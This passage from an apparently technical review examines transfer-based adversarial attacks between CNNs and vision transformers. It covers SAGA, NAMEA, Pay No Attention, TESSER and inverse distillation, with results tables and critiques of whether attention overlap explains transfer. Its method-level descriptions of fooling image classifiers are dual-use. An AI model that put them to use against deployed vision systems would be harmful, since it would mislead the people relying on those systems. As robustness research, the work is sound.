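| MAE | 8 | 39.8 | 43.1 |
| DINO and MAE | 16 | 70.2 | 69.8 |
| DINO and MAE | 8 | 57.5 | 68.0 |

Saliency raised the attack's success with MAE as the teacher and lowered it with DINO, at both step sizes. With both teachers together, it made almost no difference at the standard step and added more than ten points at the finer one, but the result was still below the best at the standard step. On simpler tasks such as CIFAR-100, it lowered the two-teacher version's success at both steps. DINO is known for attention maps that pick out the foreground object, so a better map of the object did not guide the attack better.

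## Combining gradients from both families and using areas outside attention

JAD combines the attention maps of a CNN and a transformer to train a generator. The Self-Attention blended Gradient Attack (SAGA) combines the two families without any training. It adds their loss gradients at each step and gives the transformer's gradient more weight where the transformer attends. A later attack, NAMEA, takes extra gradients from the areas that its surrogates do not attend to. If attended regions accounted for most of the transfer, those extra gradients should add little.

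### Blending two gradients with an attention map

*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) introduced SAGA to test a simple defence that randomly picks one of two models, a CNN or a vision transformer, to classify each image. Perturbations made on one family often failed to fool the other, so the pair looked hard to attack.

SAGA moves the image along the sign of a blended gradient:

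$$G = \alpha_C\, \nabla J_C + \alpha_T\, \big(\phi \odot \nabla J_T\big)$$

Here J_C and J_T are the losses of the CNN and the transformer, and the attacker chooses the weights α_C and α_T. The map φ comes from attention rollout, and ⊙ multiplies it by the transformer's gradient pixel by pixel. The printed formula for φ also multiplies the rollout map by the image, so the transformer's gradient is weighted less at dark pixels than at bright ones.

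φ is never negative, so it can't reverse the sign of the transformer's gradient. Each step keeps only the sign of G, so in an attack on the transformer alone the map would change nothing except at pixels where φ is exactly zero. In the combined attack, it matters only where the two models' gradients have opposite signs. Suppose the transformer's gradient at a pixel is +2, the CNN's is −1, and both weights are 0.5. If φ is 0.9, the sum is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, and the pixel changes in the direction that increases the transformer's loss. If φ is 0.2, the sum is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the pixel changes in the CNN's direction instead. Where the signs differ, the map therefore favours the transformer's direction at pixels the transformer attends to and the CNN's elsewhere, which divides the image between the models rather than finding a region they share.

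Mahmood and colleagues jointly attacked a large vision transformer and a Big Transfer model, a ResNet-style CNN pretrained on a much larger dataset. They limited the perturbation to about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and about 16/255 on ImageNet. They report success rates of 74.0% on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 91.8% on ImageNet, although their detailed results imply 87.3% for ImageNet. Success depended heavily on the weights given to the two models' gradients.

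| Dataset | Weight of transformer | Weight of CNN | Transformer still correct (%) | CNN still correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 94.9 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 27.3 | 24.7 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 56.7 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet | 0.99 | 0.01 | 13.3 | 12.0 |

With equal weights, the attack fooled the CNN but barely affected the CIFAR-10 transformer, presumably because the CNN's gradients were much larger and determined the direction of the change at nearly every pixel where the two gradients disagreed. It is unknown how much the attention map contributes, because Mahmood and colleagues compared SAGA only with a basic blend of the two gradients that lacked both the map and the tuned weights, and no experiment removed the map alone.

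### Joint vulnerability without transfer

SAGA needs the gradients of both models in the pair, so neither is an unseen target. Its success shows that one small perturbation can fool both a particular CNN and a particular transformer, but not that a perturbation made using only one of them would fool the other. Mahmood and colleagues say that the attack would not work without knowledge of the models.

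SAGA fooled both models at once less often than its headline success rates suggest. Those rates average over the two models, because the defence picks one at random. On CIFAR-10, SAGA fooled the transformer on 72.7% of images and the CNN on 75.3%, so it must have fooled both on between 48.0% and 72.7%. The same calculation for ImageNet gives a range of 74.7% to 86.7%.

A single perturbation can fool two models that share no sensitive region. For example, a transformer might recognise a goldfinch only by its head, and a CNN only by its wing. An attacker who knows both models can perturb the head to fool the transformer and the wing to fool the CNN. If the perturbation is limited per pixel, changing the wing doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the head, so both attacks can be at full strength.

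The pair classified more images correctly when the attacker could not see its gradients. In one CIFAR-10 test, the attacker had all the training images, used the pair to label them, and trained a substitute transformer on those labels. The pair correctly classified 57% of images perturbed using the substitute, compared with 26.0% under SAGA. The attacker still had access to the pair's labels, which a pure transfer attack does not.

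### How NAMEA uses the unattended area

Zou and colleagues designed NAMEA for models the attacker has not seen. From a masking experiment with ResNet-18, they had concluded that transformers probably focus on areas outside a CNN's attention, and vice versa. JAD, by contrast, is based on the premise that the two families respond to the same areas.

NAMEA uses four small surrogates, two transformers (ViT-T and DeiT-T) and two CNNs (ResNet-18 and Inception-v3). Each of its ten main steps works as follows:

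1. The attack makes a copy of the current image and perturbs it with 16 ordinary gradient steps, each on one surrogate in random order.
2. It makes a second copy and takes 16 more steps with the same sequence of surrogates. Before each gradient, it computes the surrogate's Grad-CAM map of the first copy and replaces every pixel of the second copy that scores 0.6 or more with random noise.
3. It adds the two resulting gradients and moves the real image along the sign of the sum.

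Zou and colleagues call the first stage "attention meta-training", but nothing in it refers to an attention map. Its gradient covers the whole image, inside and outside the attended area. The sum is

$$g = g_{\text{whole}} + g_{\text{rest}} \odot (1 - M)$$

where M is 1 in the attended area and 0 elsewhere. The second gradient has no effect inside the attended area, where the update follows the ordinary gradient alone. Outside it, both gradients count. NAMEA therefore perturbs the entire image and does not avoid the places its surrogates attend to.

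As printed, the formula uses only the last gradient from each series of 16. The earlier steps matter because they bring the two copies much closer to fooling the surrogates before the last gradient is computed. NAMEA also rescales the second gradient, strengthening the middle layers of the CNNs and damping weak channels in the transformers.

The method takes 320 gradient calculations per image, plus the maps. Zou and colleagues measured its running time at 0.91 seconds per image. An attack that averages the surrogates' predictions took 0.03 seconds, and SMER, an earlier attack that uses the surrogates one at a time and learns how to weight them, took 0.70 seconds. SMER is the fairer comparison because its running time is similar.

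### Results on unseen models

The attacks targeted nine vision transformers and eight CNNs, none of them used as surrogates, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives average success rates for three versions of the underlying attack.

| Underlying attack | Transformers, SMER (%) | Transformers, NAMEA (%) | CNNs, SMER (%) | CNNs, NAMEA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative sign steps | 32.6 | 46.7 | 38.7 | 51.0 |
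| With momentum | 48.4 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 63.2 |
| With momentum and random inputs | 72.1 | 77.5 | 78.5 | 83.7 |

NAMEA improved transfer to both families by similar amounts, but its success still varied a lot between targets. With plain iterative steps, it fooled DeiT-B, a larger relative of one surrogate, 63.0% of the time, but Swin-B only 21.8%. On six models that mix convolutions with self-attention, the momentum version averaged 48.3%, compared with 38.7% for SMER.

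Zou and colleagues then removed parts of the attack. Without the non-attention stage, average success over the 17 targets fell by 9.2 points. Without the ordinary stage it fell by 7.4 points, and without the rescaling by about 2. The gradient from outside the attended area thus did slightly better on its own than the ordinary gradient did. (Each step excludes the attended area of only one surrogate, so over ten steps this version may still change most of the image.)

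They also varied what the second copy contained. Keeping only the unattended area worked better than keeping only the attended area or random patches of 56 × 56 pixels. The three versions differ in more than location, so location may not fully explain this result. The unattended area is usually most of the picture, while a 56 × 56 patch covers one sixteenth of a 224 × 224 image, and an attended area with a threshold of 0.6 may also be small. A surrogate given more of the bird and its surroundings can produce a more useful gradient. The attended-area version also filled the rest of the image with zeros. In a separate test with plain iterative steps, filling the hidden area with noise beat filling it with zeros or ones by about 2.7 points, so the type of filling may account for some of the difference.

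It made almost no difference whether the surrogate for the second gradient was the same model as in the first stage, another model of the same family or one from the other family. Zou and colleagues explain that random selection already covers enough combinations. But if transformers focused particularly on the areas a CNN doesn't attend to, one might expect switching families between the two stages to help somewhat.

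### Leaving attention out of the gradient

Research on attacks from transformer surrogates offers another reason to doubt that attention helps transfer, but there "attention" means self-attention, the computation that mixes information between patches, rather than a map of the image. One can change how an attack treats this computation without changing the map.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, did this with an attack called Pay No Attention (PNA). A self-attention head multiplies its table of weights A by the patches' values V. Both depend on the image, so by the product rule a small change in the image alters the output Z in two ways:

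$$dZ = A\,dV + (dA)\,V$$

The perturbation can change the values that patches contribute or the attention weight each patch gets. PNA treats these weights as constants when it computes the gradient, setting their differential, dA, to zero.

Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.8 to the goldfinch's head, whose value is 5, and 0.2 to a branch, whose value is 1. The output is 4.2. Lowering the first value to 4 reduces the output to 3.4. Shifting 0.1 of the weight from the bird to the branch instead reduces it to 3.8. An ordinary gradient includes the effects of changing both values and weights, while PNA's gradient includes only the effect of changing values.

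PNA does not change the attention weights, so the surrogate makes the same prediction for a given image with or without it, and the rollout map is identical. A patch with a large weight also still passes on a large gradient through its value. PNA therefore removes information about how to manipulate attention but, despite its name, does not turn the perturbation away from attended areas.

Wei and colleagues argue that this information is too specific to the surrogate. They divided the 12 self-attention layers of ViT-B/16 into three groups of four and tested all eight combinations of blocking or keeping the gradient through the attention weights in each group. Transfer was best when they blocked it in every layer and worst when they kept it in every layer. This fits the results for A-SAGE, which deliberately disrupts attention patterns and transfers poorly from ViT-B to ResNet-50.

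PNA is one part of a larger attack. A second part, PatchOut, applies and updates the perturbation on a random 130 of the 196 patches at each step. Over ten steps, a given patch has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of never being selected, so almost the whole image ends up perturbed. The third part is a loss term that rewards a perturbation with a larger Euclidean size within the per-pixel limit. The table shows average success with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, on 2,000 images with a per-pixel limit of 16/255.

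| Parts used | Transformers (%) | Ordinary CNNs (%) | Robustly trained CNNs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.97 | 10.63 | 5.50 |
| PatchOut | 34.92 | 12.55 | 7.07 |
| Larger Euclidean size | 37.79 | 16.55 | 10.00 |
| PNA | 42.47 | 18.75 | 10.97 |
| All three | 59.15 | 36.23 | 23.87 |

PNA helped the most of the three, and it helped against both families. (Elsewhere in the paper, Wei and colleagues give the transformer baseline as 29.92%, which would make PNA's gain 12.6 points instead of 15.5.) PatchOut added eight points on transformers without using a map to choose the patches. Rewarding a larger perturbation added more than that, so an attack can gain from using its perturbation budget more fully as well as from aiming better.

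Wei and colleagues also tested Wu and colleagues' Grad-CAM attack with transformer surrogates. It fooled other transformers between 1.0% and 3.7% of the time, compared with more than 20% for plain iterative steps. They attribute this to large differences in the regions that different transformers rely on, which would count against the shared-region hypothesis. But an attack that still raises the classification loss should not do so much worse than plain iteration, and in the 2026 benchmark the Grad-CAM attack did about as well as plain iteration. A poor fit between the attack and the transformer surrogates is at least as likely an explanation.

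### Randomising attention inside the surrogate

PNA changes only the backward pass, in which the attack computes gradients. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also change how the surrogate computes its prediction. They first found that dropping a few attention blocks at random improved average transfer to 13 models, while dropping too many reduced it. Removing blocks discards a lot of information, so they looked for a milder change.

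Their Attention Map Diversification multiplies each self-attention weight by its own random number and applies the softmax again:

$$A' = \mathrm{softmax}(A \odot M)$$

The random numbers in M range from 1 − d to 1 + d. For ViT-B, d is 25, so a multiplier can be anything from −24 to 26. The method applies to five of the model's 12 blocks.

With 196 patches and a class token, the average weight in a row is about 0.005. Multiplying it by 26 gives only 0.13, and the softmax turns numbers this close to zero into nearly equal weights. But a patch with a weight of 0.4 gets almost all the weight in the row when the multiplier is 26, and almost none when it is −24. In those blocks, a new random pattern largely replaces the surrogate's original pattern of attention at every attack step.

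Ren and colleagues point out that this also weakens the gradient through the attention weights. A softmax passes on little gradient when its outputs are close to 0 or 1, so the method gradually reduces the gradient that PNA removes outright. A second component, Momentum Token Embedding, stabilises the patch vectors. At each attack step it adds a sum of the vectors from earlier steps, with older steps weighted less, much as momentum does with gradients.

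Together, the two components form Forward Propagation Refinement, which outperformed the best earlier method that modifies only the backward pass by up to 7.0% on average. The comparison included Wei and colleagues' attack and two methods that limit extreme or unhelpful gradients inside a transformer. The 7.0% gain is for the whole method, not for diversified attention alone. Ren and colleagues also used different settings for each of their four surrogates.

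A perturbation can evidently transfer well without preserving the surrogate's attention pattern, which is some evidence against the idea that the pattern itself makes perturbations transfer. This result is only weak evidence about which regions of the image are sensitive, because the bird's patches may still supply the largest gradients through their value vectors, whichever patches a randomised block gives most weight to.

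### Better locations or more varied gradients

NAMEA gives more direct evidence about location because it uses Grad-CAM maps to decide which areas to hide. Gradients from outside the areas that models attend to transferred to both families and improved the combined attack. This contradicts a strong form of the shared-region hypothesis, in which nearly all transfer comes from attended areas.

They are compatible with a weaker form. Suppose the attended area covers 15% of the image and the target's gradients there are on average three times as large as elsewhere. The attended area then holds 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.85), or about 35% of the total gradient size, and the remaining 65% lies outside. Under a per-pixel limit, an attack on the larger, unattended area can be effective even if all models are most sensitive in exactly the same places. NAMEA's success therefore doesn't establish that transformers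 attend to areas that CNNs don't.

Another possible explanation for NAMEA's gains is that varying the input helps, regardless of which area is hidden. NAMEA gives its surrogates a second, altered version of the image, and attacks that average over varied images usually transfer better. Consistent with this, NAMEA's lead over SMER was smaller when both attacks already used momentum and random inputs than when they used plain iterative steps. It shrank from 14.1 points to 5.4 on transformers and from 12.3 to 5.2 on CNNs. Part of that may be a ceiling effect, since success rates near 80% leave less room for improvement. PatchOut and Attention Map Diversification also achieve gains from random variation without choosing a location.

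Zou and colleagues anticipated the objection and ran two controls. In one, they kept NAMEA's two copies but replaced the masked copy with one whose blocks BSR had shuffled and rotated. In the other, they gave SMER shuffled copies in each inner loop. NAMEA with its attention masks beat both. They argue that gradients from randomly transformed images conflict with one another, while gradients from the unattended area complement the ordinary ones.

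The control rules out the simplest version of the reply, that any second varied copy would work equally well, but it doesn't show whether the mask has to follow attention. Shuffling moves every block of the bird, whereas NAMEA leaves the visible parts in position, so the two copies differ in how much they disturb the image as well as in what they hide. A closer control would add noise to a random area as large and compact as the attended one. The random patches in the ablation did not test this, because they marked areas to keep rather than hide.

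NAMEA's success was highest when it hid pixels scoring at least 0.6 and declined when the threshold was higher or lower. Raising the threshold hides fewer pixels, until the second copy is nearly the whole image. The decline at higher thresholds therefore suggests that hiding pixels helps beyond the effect of the extra gradient calculations.

If transformers focused on the areas that CNNs ignore, as the original premise holds, NAMEA should be able to find those areas with CNN surrogates alone. When Zou and colleagues tested it with only CNN surrogates and plain iterative steps, it fooled the transformers 13.4% of the time, barely more than the 11.3% of AdaEA, a rival method that filters out disagreements between the surrogates' gradients. With two CNNs and one small transformer as surrogates, NAMEA's success rate on transformers rose to 28.4%, while its success rate on CNNs was about the same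 in both cases (41.8% and 43.3%). Gradients from a single transformer helped far more against other transformers than gradients from the areas outside the CNNs' attention.

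## What limits transfer between very different architectures

NAMEA's gain from a single transformer surrogate suggests that something other than location limits transfer between the two families. Researchers have proposed that the families learn different features, combine information differently, or respond to different spatial frequencies.

### The first measurements

In 2021, Mahmood and colleagues found that transfer between vision transformers and other models was unexpectedly low. For each pair of ImageNet models, they used 1,000 images that both models classified correctly, limited perturbations to about 16/255, and recorded the result of the best of three standard attacks. The table shows some of their results. BiT-50 is a small model from the Big Transfer family, and one of the large transformers takes images of 512 × 512 pixels instead of 224 × 224.

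| Surrogate (success rate, %) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/16, 512 pixels | BiT-50 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 89.1 | 39.6 | 40.8 | 44.0 | 40.1 |
| BiT-50 | 9.8 | 8.4 | 11.8 | – | 24.7 | 18.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 55.3 | – | 86.7 |

The transfer success rate is close to 90% between the most similar models and mostly below 50% between families. But transfer can also be weak within a family. BiT-50 is a ResNet-style CNN, yet its perturbations fooled ResNet-50 only 24.7% of the time, about as often as ResNet-50's perturbations fooled ViT-B/16. Perturbations made on ViT-B/16 worked less well on the 512-pixel transformer than on ResNet-50, although resizing the perturbation may explain part of the difference.

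Shared training data did not guarantee transfer either. The BiT models and the transformers were both trained on a larger dataset before ImageNet, but perturbations made on BiT-50 fooled ViT-B/16 only 9.8% of the time. BiT-50's perturbations had success rates below 25% on all six other models, while perturbations made on those models fooled BiT-50 between 28.0% and 55.3% of the time. Some of the variation therefore comes from individual models, not from how well a pair matches.

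### Success rates since then

Transfer between the families is now much higher, but it still depends on the direction. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Geometric Inverse Distillation for Enhancing Adversarial Transferability*, tested many attacks at 16/255. One attack, which averages gradients over darkened copies of the image, fooled ViT-B/16 22.5% of the time when crafted on ResNet-50, and fooled ResNet-50 54.8% of the time when crafted on ViT-B/16. With other attacks, success from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 ranged from 18.6% to 64.7%.

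*ViT-EnsembleAttack* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the highest transfer rates from transformers to CNNs. The attack uses four surrogates and randomly drops attention heads, rescales self-attention weights and mixes features in each. It sets the amount of randomness for each surrogate by measuring how well that surrogate's perturbations fool the other three. It also gives more weight to surrogates with a low loss and takes steps three times the usual size. It does not select a region of the image.

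| Parts used at 16/255 (average success, %) | Transformers | CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of four surrogates | 70.5 | 48.1 |
| Larger steps only | 87.1 | 65.5 |
| Random changes to the surrogates only | 93.4 | 78.8 |
| All parts | 98.4 | 88.3 |

Larger steps alone added 17 points on CNNs, so a weak baseline can make a clever attack look better than it is. The 88.3% is also an average over four underlying attacks, with results from about 80% for plain iterative steps to 97% with random resizing. Even within the plain version, success was 90.3% on Inception-v3 and 61.8% on an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet. All seven CNN targets were Inception or ResNet designs. (The paper also lists a hybrid target, but its figure equals the average of the seven CNNs in every row, so it is probably a mislabelled average.)

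The number of surrogates makes a large difference. In *TESSER*, a momentum attack using ViT-B/16 as the only surrogate fooled the same seven CNNs 24.9% of the time on average, with the same budget and number of steps. A momentum attack on the plain average of four surrogates fooled them 57.9% of the time, though on different images. One of the four, Visformer-S, contains convolutions, which may have helped. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, perturbations made on Visformer-S fooled ResNet-50 85.0% of the time, 30 points more than those made on ViT-B/16 with the same attack.

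The perturbation budget also matters. In *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks* (Wu and Luo, 2025), a momentum attack from ResNet-50 fooled a base-size ViT 6.8% of the time at 8/255. At 16/255, the rate was 14.5% in the 2026 benchmark and 19.7% in the tests by Wu and colleagues. The two tests at 16/255 used different step sizes and may have used different versions of the models, so the five-point gap between them may not mean much.

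### Features that predict the label but are easy to change

The best-known rival to the shared-region hypothesis comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which argues that images contain "non-robust" features. These patterns help predict the label, but people barely notice them and a small perturbation can reverse them. Training only for accuracy does not discourage a classifier from using them, so two classifiers trained on similar data may learn the same ones and be vulnerable to the same perturbations.

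"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns that help to classify ordinary images. Ilyas et al. perturbed CIFAR-10 training images until a classifier gave each one a chosen wrong label, then stored the image under that label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled a cat. A new network trained on these images classified about 63% of ordinary test images correctly when the wrong labels were random, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, every class had one fixed wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible object would have learned to give wrong answers. Accuracy was still about 44%, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also apply to ordinary images.

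They also tested whether these features help explain transfer by training several architectures on perturbed images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images also tended to be the easiest to fool with perturbations from a ResNet-50. This is close to a direct test of the explanation, but all the architectures were CNNs. Finding out whether a transformer learns fewer of a ResNet's non-robust features would require the same experiment with transformers.

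In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) compared the wrong labels that different models give to adversarial examples. Models tended to make the same mistake, but even similar models sometimes made different ones, whatever the size of the perturbation. They argue that the mistakes differ when two models use the same non-robust features differently. In the goldfinch photograph, a change to the wing might contain one pattern that a CNN associates with "canary" and another that a transformer associates with "indigo bunting".

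Sensitivity to the same image region does not make two models produce the same error. Non-robust features can explain both matching and differing mistakes, but unless researchers measure those features independently of transfer, they can attribute any successful transfer to shared features and any failure to different ones.

### How the layers combine information

A second explanation starts from the internal differences that Raghu and colleagues measured between CNNs and transformers. For example, they found no close match in CNNs for the final third of a transformer. They compared activations and did not test transfer, so their results don't show that these differences protect a target. Wu and Luo suspected that a CNN's perturbations fail on transformers because the CNN's early layers cannot relate distant parts of the image, and they tried to change that difference.

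The feature permutation attack moves values around in some of the surrogate's feature maps, the grids of responses in its channels. One version shuffles values across the whole map, and the other swaps neighbouring values. The researchers tested both with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 5,000 images that the models had classified correctly. The table averages the results by model family. MLP models mix patches through fully connected layers, without standard convolutions or self-attention.

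| Attack (average success, %) | Seven CNNs | Four transformers | Three MLP models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative sign steps | 34.3 | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| Shuffling across the whole map | 50.1 | 16.1 | 19.0 |
| Swapping neighbours | 60.4 | 25.5 | 30.8 |

On ViT-B, swapping neighbouring values raised the success rate from 4.4% to 25.4% with almost no extra computation. But the explanation fits the results poorly. If a lack of interaction between distant parts of the image were limiting transfer, shuffling values across the whole map should have worked better than moving them by one position. The two versions also used different layers and different shares of the channels, so their results may differ for reasons other than how far the values moved.

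Swapping neighbours also helped within ResNet-50's own family, adding 26 points on CNNs and 21 on transformers, so the difference between them grew slightly in absolute terms. A simpler explanation is that random changes stop the perturbation from fitting one exact version of ResNet-50. Repeated swaps between neighbours may also act like a slight blur, which would be consistent with the frequency explanation below.

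Perturbations made on a ResNet-50 have low success rates on MLP models, only slightly higher than on transformers. MLP models have no self-attention, so self-attention cannot be the only obstacle to transfer from a CNN.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* that transformers make better surrogates because they contain a lot of spare computation, which an attack can vary without losing its effect on the surrogate. When they randomly masked up to 40% of the scores that determine the self-attention weights, the attack's success rate on the surrogate stayed high. As they masked more, transfer first rose and then fell, peaking at a different point for each target.

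They also shuffled attention patterns between heads, so that a head combined its own values with another head's weights. Moderate shuffling improved transfer, but too much reduced it. They take this as evidence that different heads find similar robust regions. The result is consistent with that, but also with the perturbation not depending much on which patches each head attends to. The earlier results with randomised attention are ambiguous in the same way.

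The method masks a patch by setting its score to zero before the softmax, which still gives the patch a positive weight. A patch with a score of −2 would end up with about seven times its previous weight relative to unmasked patches. The experiment therefore tests the effect of disturbing attention more than the effect of making it sparse.

### Spatial frequency

Perturbations can differ in spatial frequency, which is how finely they vary across the image, as well as in location. A gradual change from lighter to darker across the bird has a low spatial frequency, while a checkerboard of alternating pixels has the highest frequency an image can hold. According to *TESSER*, perturbations transfer poorly from transformers to CNNs partly because they contain high-frequency noise specific to the surrogate.

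Its attack slightly blurs the perturbed image at each step. With the published settings, the blur leaves a uniform change intact but reduces a checkerboard pattern to about a third of its strength, so fine patterns do less to raise the surrogate's loss. High frequencies made up 45–47% of the perturbation, compared with 53–56% for ATT, an earlier attack that weakens selected gradients inside a transformer.

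These percentages come from the logarithm of each frequency's strength, which gives weak frequencies more weight. If one frequency has a strength of 1,000 and another 10, the second holds 0.01% of the energy but accounts for a quarter of the total on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The fall shows that the perturbations became smoother, but it doesn't measure the change in energy.

On unseen targets, the attack beat ATT by 4.6 points on transformers, 6.8 on ordinary CNNs and 9.7 on adversarially trained CNNs. The gains were larger on targets less like the surrogate, as the frequency explanation would predict. The paper reports larger gains of 7.2 points on transformers and 10.9 on CNNs, but its detailed results do not support these figures, and its transformer averages include the surrogates.

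Smoothing may not explain the attack's success, because the attack also blocks gradients through the attention weights in deep layers and reweights each patch's gradient according to how strongly the patch activates the network. The main ablation varied only where the reweighting was applied. According to the paper's text, the reweighting favours important patches, but the printed formula gives the most active patch the smallest weight. If the software follows the formula, the attack works well while reducing the influence of the patches it identifies as most important, which would weaken the case for the shared-region hypothesis.

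Results from CNN surrogates are less favourable to the frequency explanation. The translation-invariant attack by Dong and colleagues also smooths the gradient. In tests by Wu and colleagues with MobileNet, a small CNN, as the surrogate, its perturbations fooled Swin 6.6% of the time, compared with 16.2% for the momentum attack, and PiT 10.9% of the time, compared with 17.9%. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, however, it raised success on an adversarially trained Inception-v3 from 31.2% to 51.5%. The attacks may differ in other settings, but the pattern suggests that smoothness helps against some CNNs but does not generally improve transfer between families.

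An attention map does not show how a model will respond to different patterns in the same area. A fine checkerboard and a broad change in brightness can cover the same part of the wing and stay within the same perturbation budget, yet affect two models very differently.

### Which design choices matter

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, measured how similar models are by how well adversarial perturbations transfer between them. For each pair among 69 ImageNet classifiers, they took images that both models classified correctly, made perturbations on each model and tested them on the other. The similarity score is the logarithm of the average success rate in the two directions. If the rates are 44% and 24%, the score is the logarithm of their average, 34.

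They then asked which design choices best predicted the score. The basic type of architecture, such as CNN or transformer, was the most important. The design of the input stage, including how the first layer processes the image and what image size the model takes, was about as important. That fits the poor transfer from ViT-B/16 to the 512-pixel transformer, two models from the same family with different input sizes.

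The study provides much broader evidence than a comparison of one CNN with one transformer. But models of one type often share training methods, and a statistical ranking of design choices cannot fully separate the effects of architecture from those of training. Jiang and Chen's results with adversarially trained surrogates show how much training could matter. The score also averages transfer in both directions, so it cannot explain why perturbations often transfer better from transformers than to them.

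### Changing the loss instead of the location

Inverse distillation raises transfer in both directions without an attention map, a second surrogate or any change to the network. Despite its name, it doesn't train a student. Wu and colleagues keep the usual loss J and add a term that pushes the surrogate's prediction q for the perturbed image away from its prediction p for the clean one:

$$J(x',y) + \gamma \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

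The new term covers every label to which the surrogate assigned appreciable probability, while the usual loss concerns only the correct one. If the surrogate's prediction on the clean image was 0.9 for "goldfinch" and 0.1 for "canary", the new term penalises the model's confidence in both, with nine times as much weight on "goldfinch".

Inverse distillation improved attack success on 11 of 12 unseen targets when Visformer-S was the surrogate, and on all 12 when ViT-B/16 was the surrogate. The average gain was almost the same within model families as across them.

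| Transformer surrogate | Gain on nine CNNs (points) | Gain on three transformers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Visformer-S | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

The method therefore seems to make perturbations more general without specifically addressing the difference between families. The gain in transfer from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 ranged from about one point with a momentum attack to 20 points with a stronger gradient method.

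The reason it works is less clear. At the default γ of 0.01, the new term should have little influence. For example, when the surrogate's prediction is 0.5 for each of the two birds, the usual loss pushes down the "goldfinch" score with a strength of 0.5, and the new term adds only 0.004. Replacing the new term with a squared difference reportedly caused large drops in success even on the surrogate, which would also be surprising if the term had so little weight. The software may scale the two terms differently from the formula.

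Wu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for transfer. They prove that, under certain conditions, two models share many of the directions in which a small change to the image most strongly alters their predictions. One condition is that both models' predictions, and the way those predictions respond to each pixel, are close to those of a common reference model. For a CNN and a transformer, this assumes much of what needs explaining, and the experiments do not measure this closeness. Even if the models share these directions, the guarantee of transfer also requires the perturbation to point the right way for the target model, which is the same requirement that gradient alignment captures.

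### What attention overlap adds

The overlap between two models' maps of a clean image does not depend on the attack. In the 2026 benchmark, changing only the attack raised the success rate of ResNet-50 perturbations against ViT from 7.5% to 90.6%, so overlap cannot explain any of that increase. The stronger attack may make better use of the shared region, but the improvement would then be due to the quality of the perturbation rather than the existence of that region.

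Overlap could still help explain why, under a single attack, perturbations transfer better between some pairs of models than others, but there are other strong explanations. A target may be easy to fool, as BiT-50 was, or a surrogate may produce perturbations that work poorly on every target. Similar input stages could also cause both overlap and transfer.

None of the main studies has yet compared these explanations by measuring both attention overlap and gradient alignment. Zeng and colleagues measured attention overlap, while Demontis and colleagues and Jiang and Chen measured gradient alignment. Wu and colleagues draw on the work on gradient alignment but measured neither. On this evidence, attention overlap is a plausible minor influence on transfer between CNNs and transformers, with little reason to treat it as the main one.

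Hwang and colleagues used 69 classifiers, which form 4,692 combinations of surrogate and target. A set of models that large would allow a proper comparison. Researchers could run one attack on every combination and predict its success rate from each surrogate's general strength, each target's general vulnerability, and gradient alignment averaged over the steps of the attack. They could then add the overlap of the attention maps inside the object and check whether the predictions improve for model families left out of the fit. If they did, overlap would contain information about transfer that the other measurements miss.
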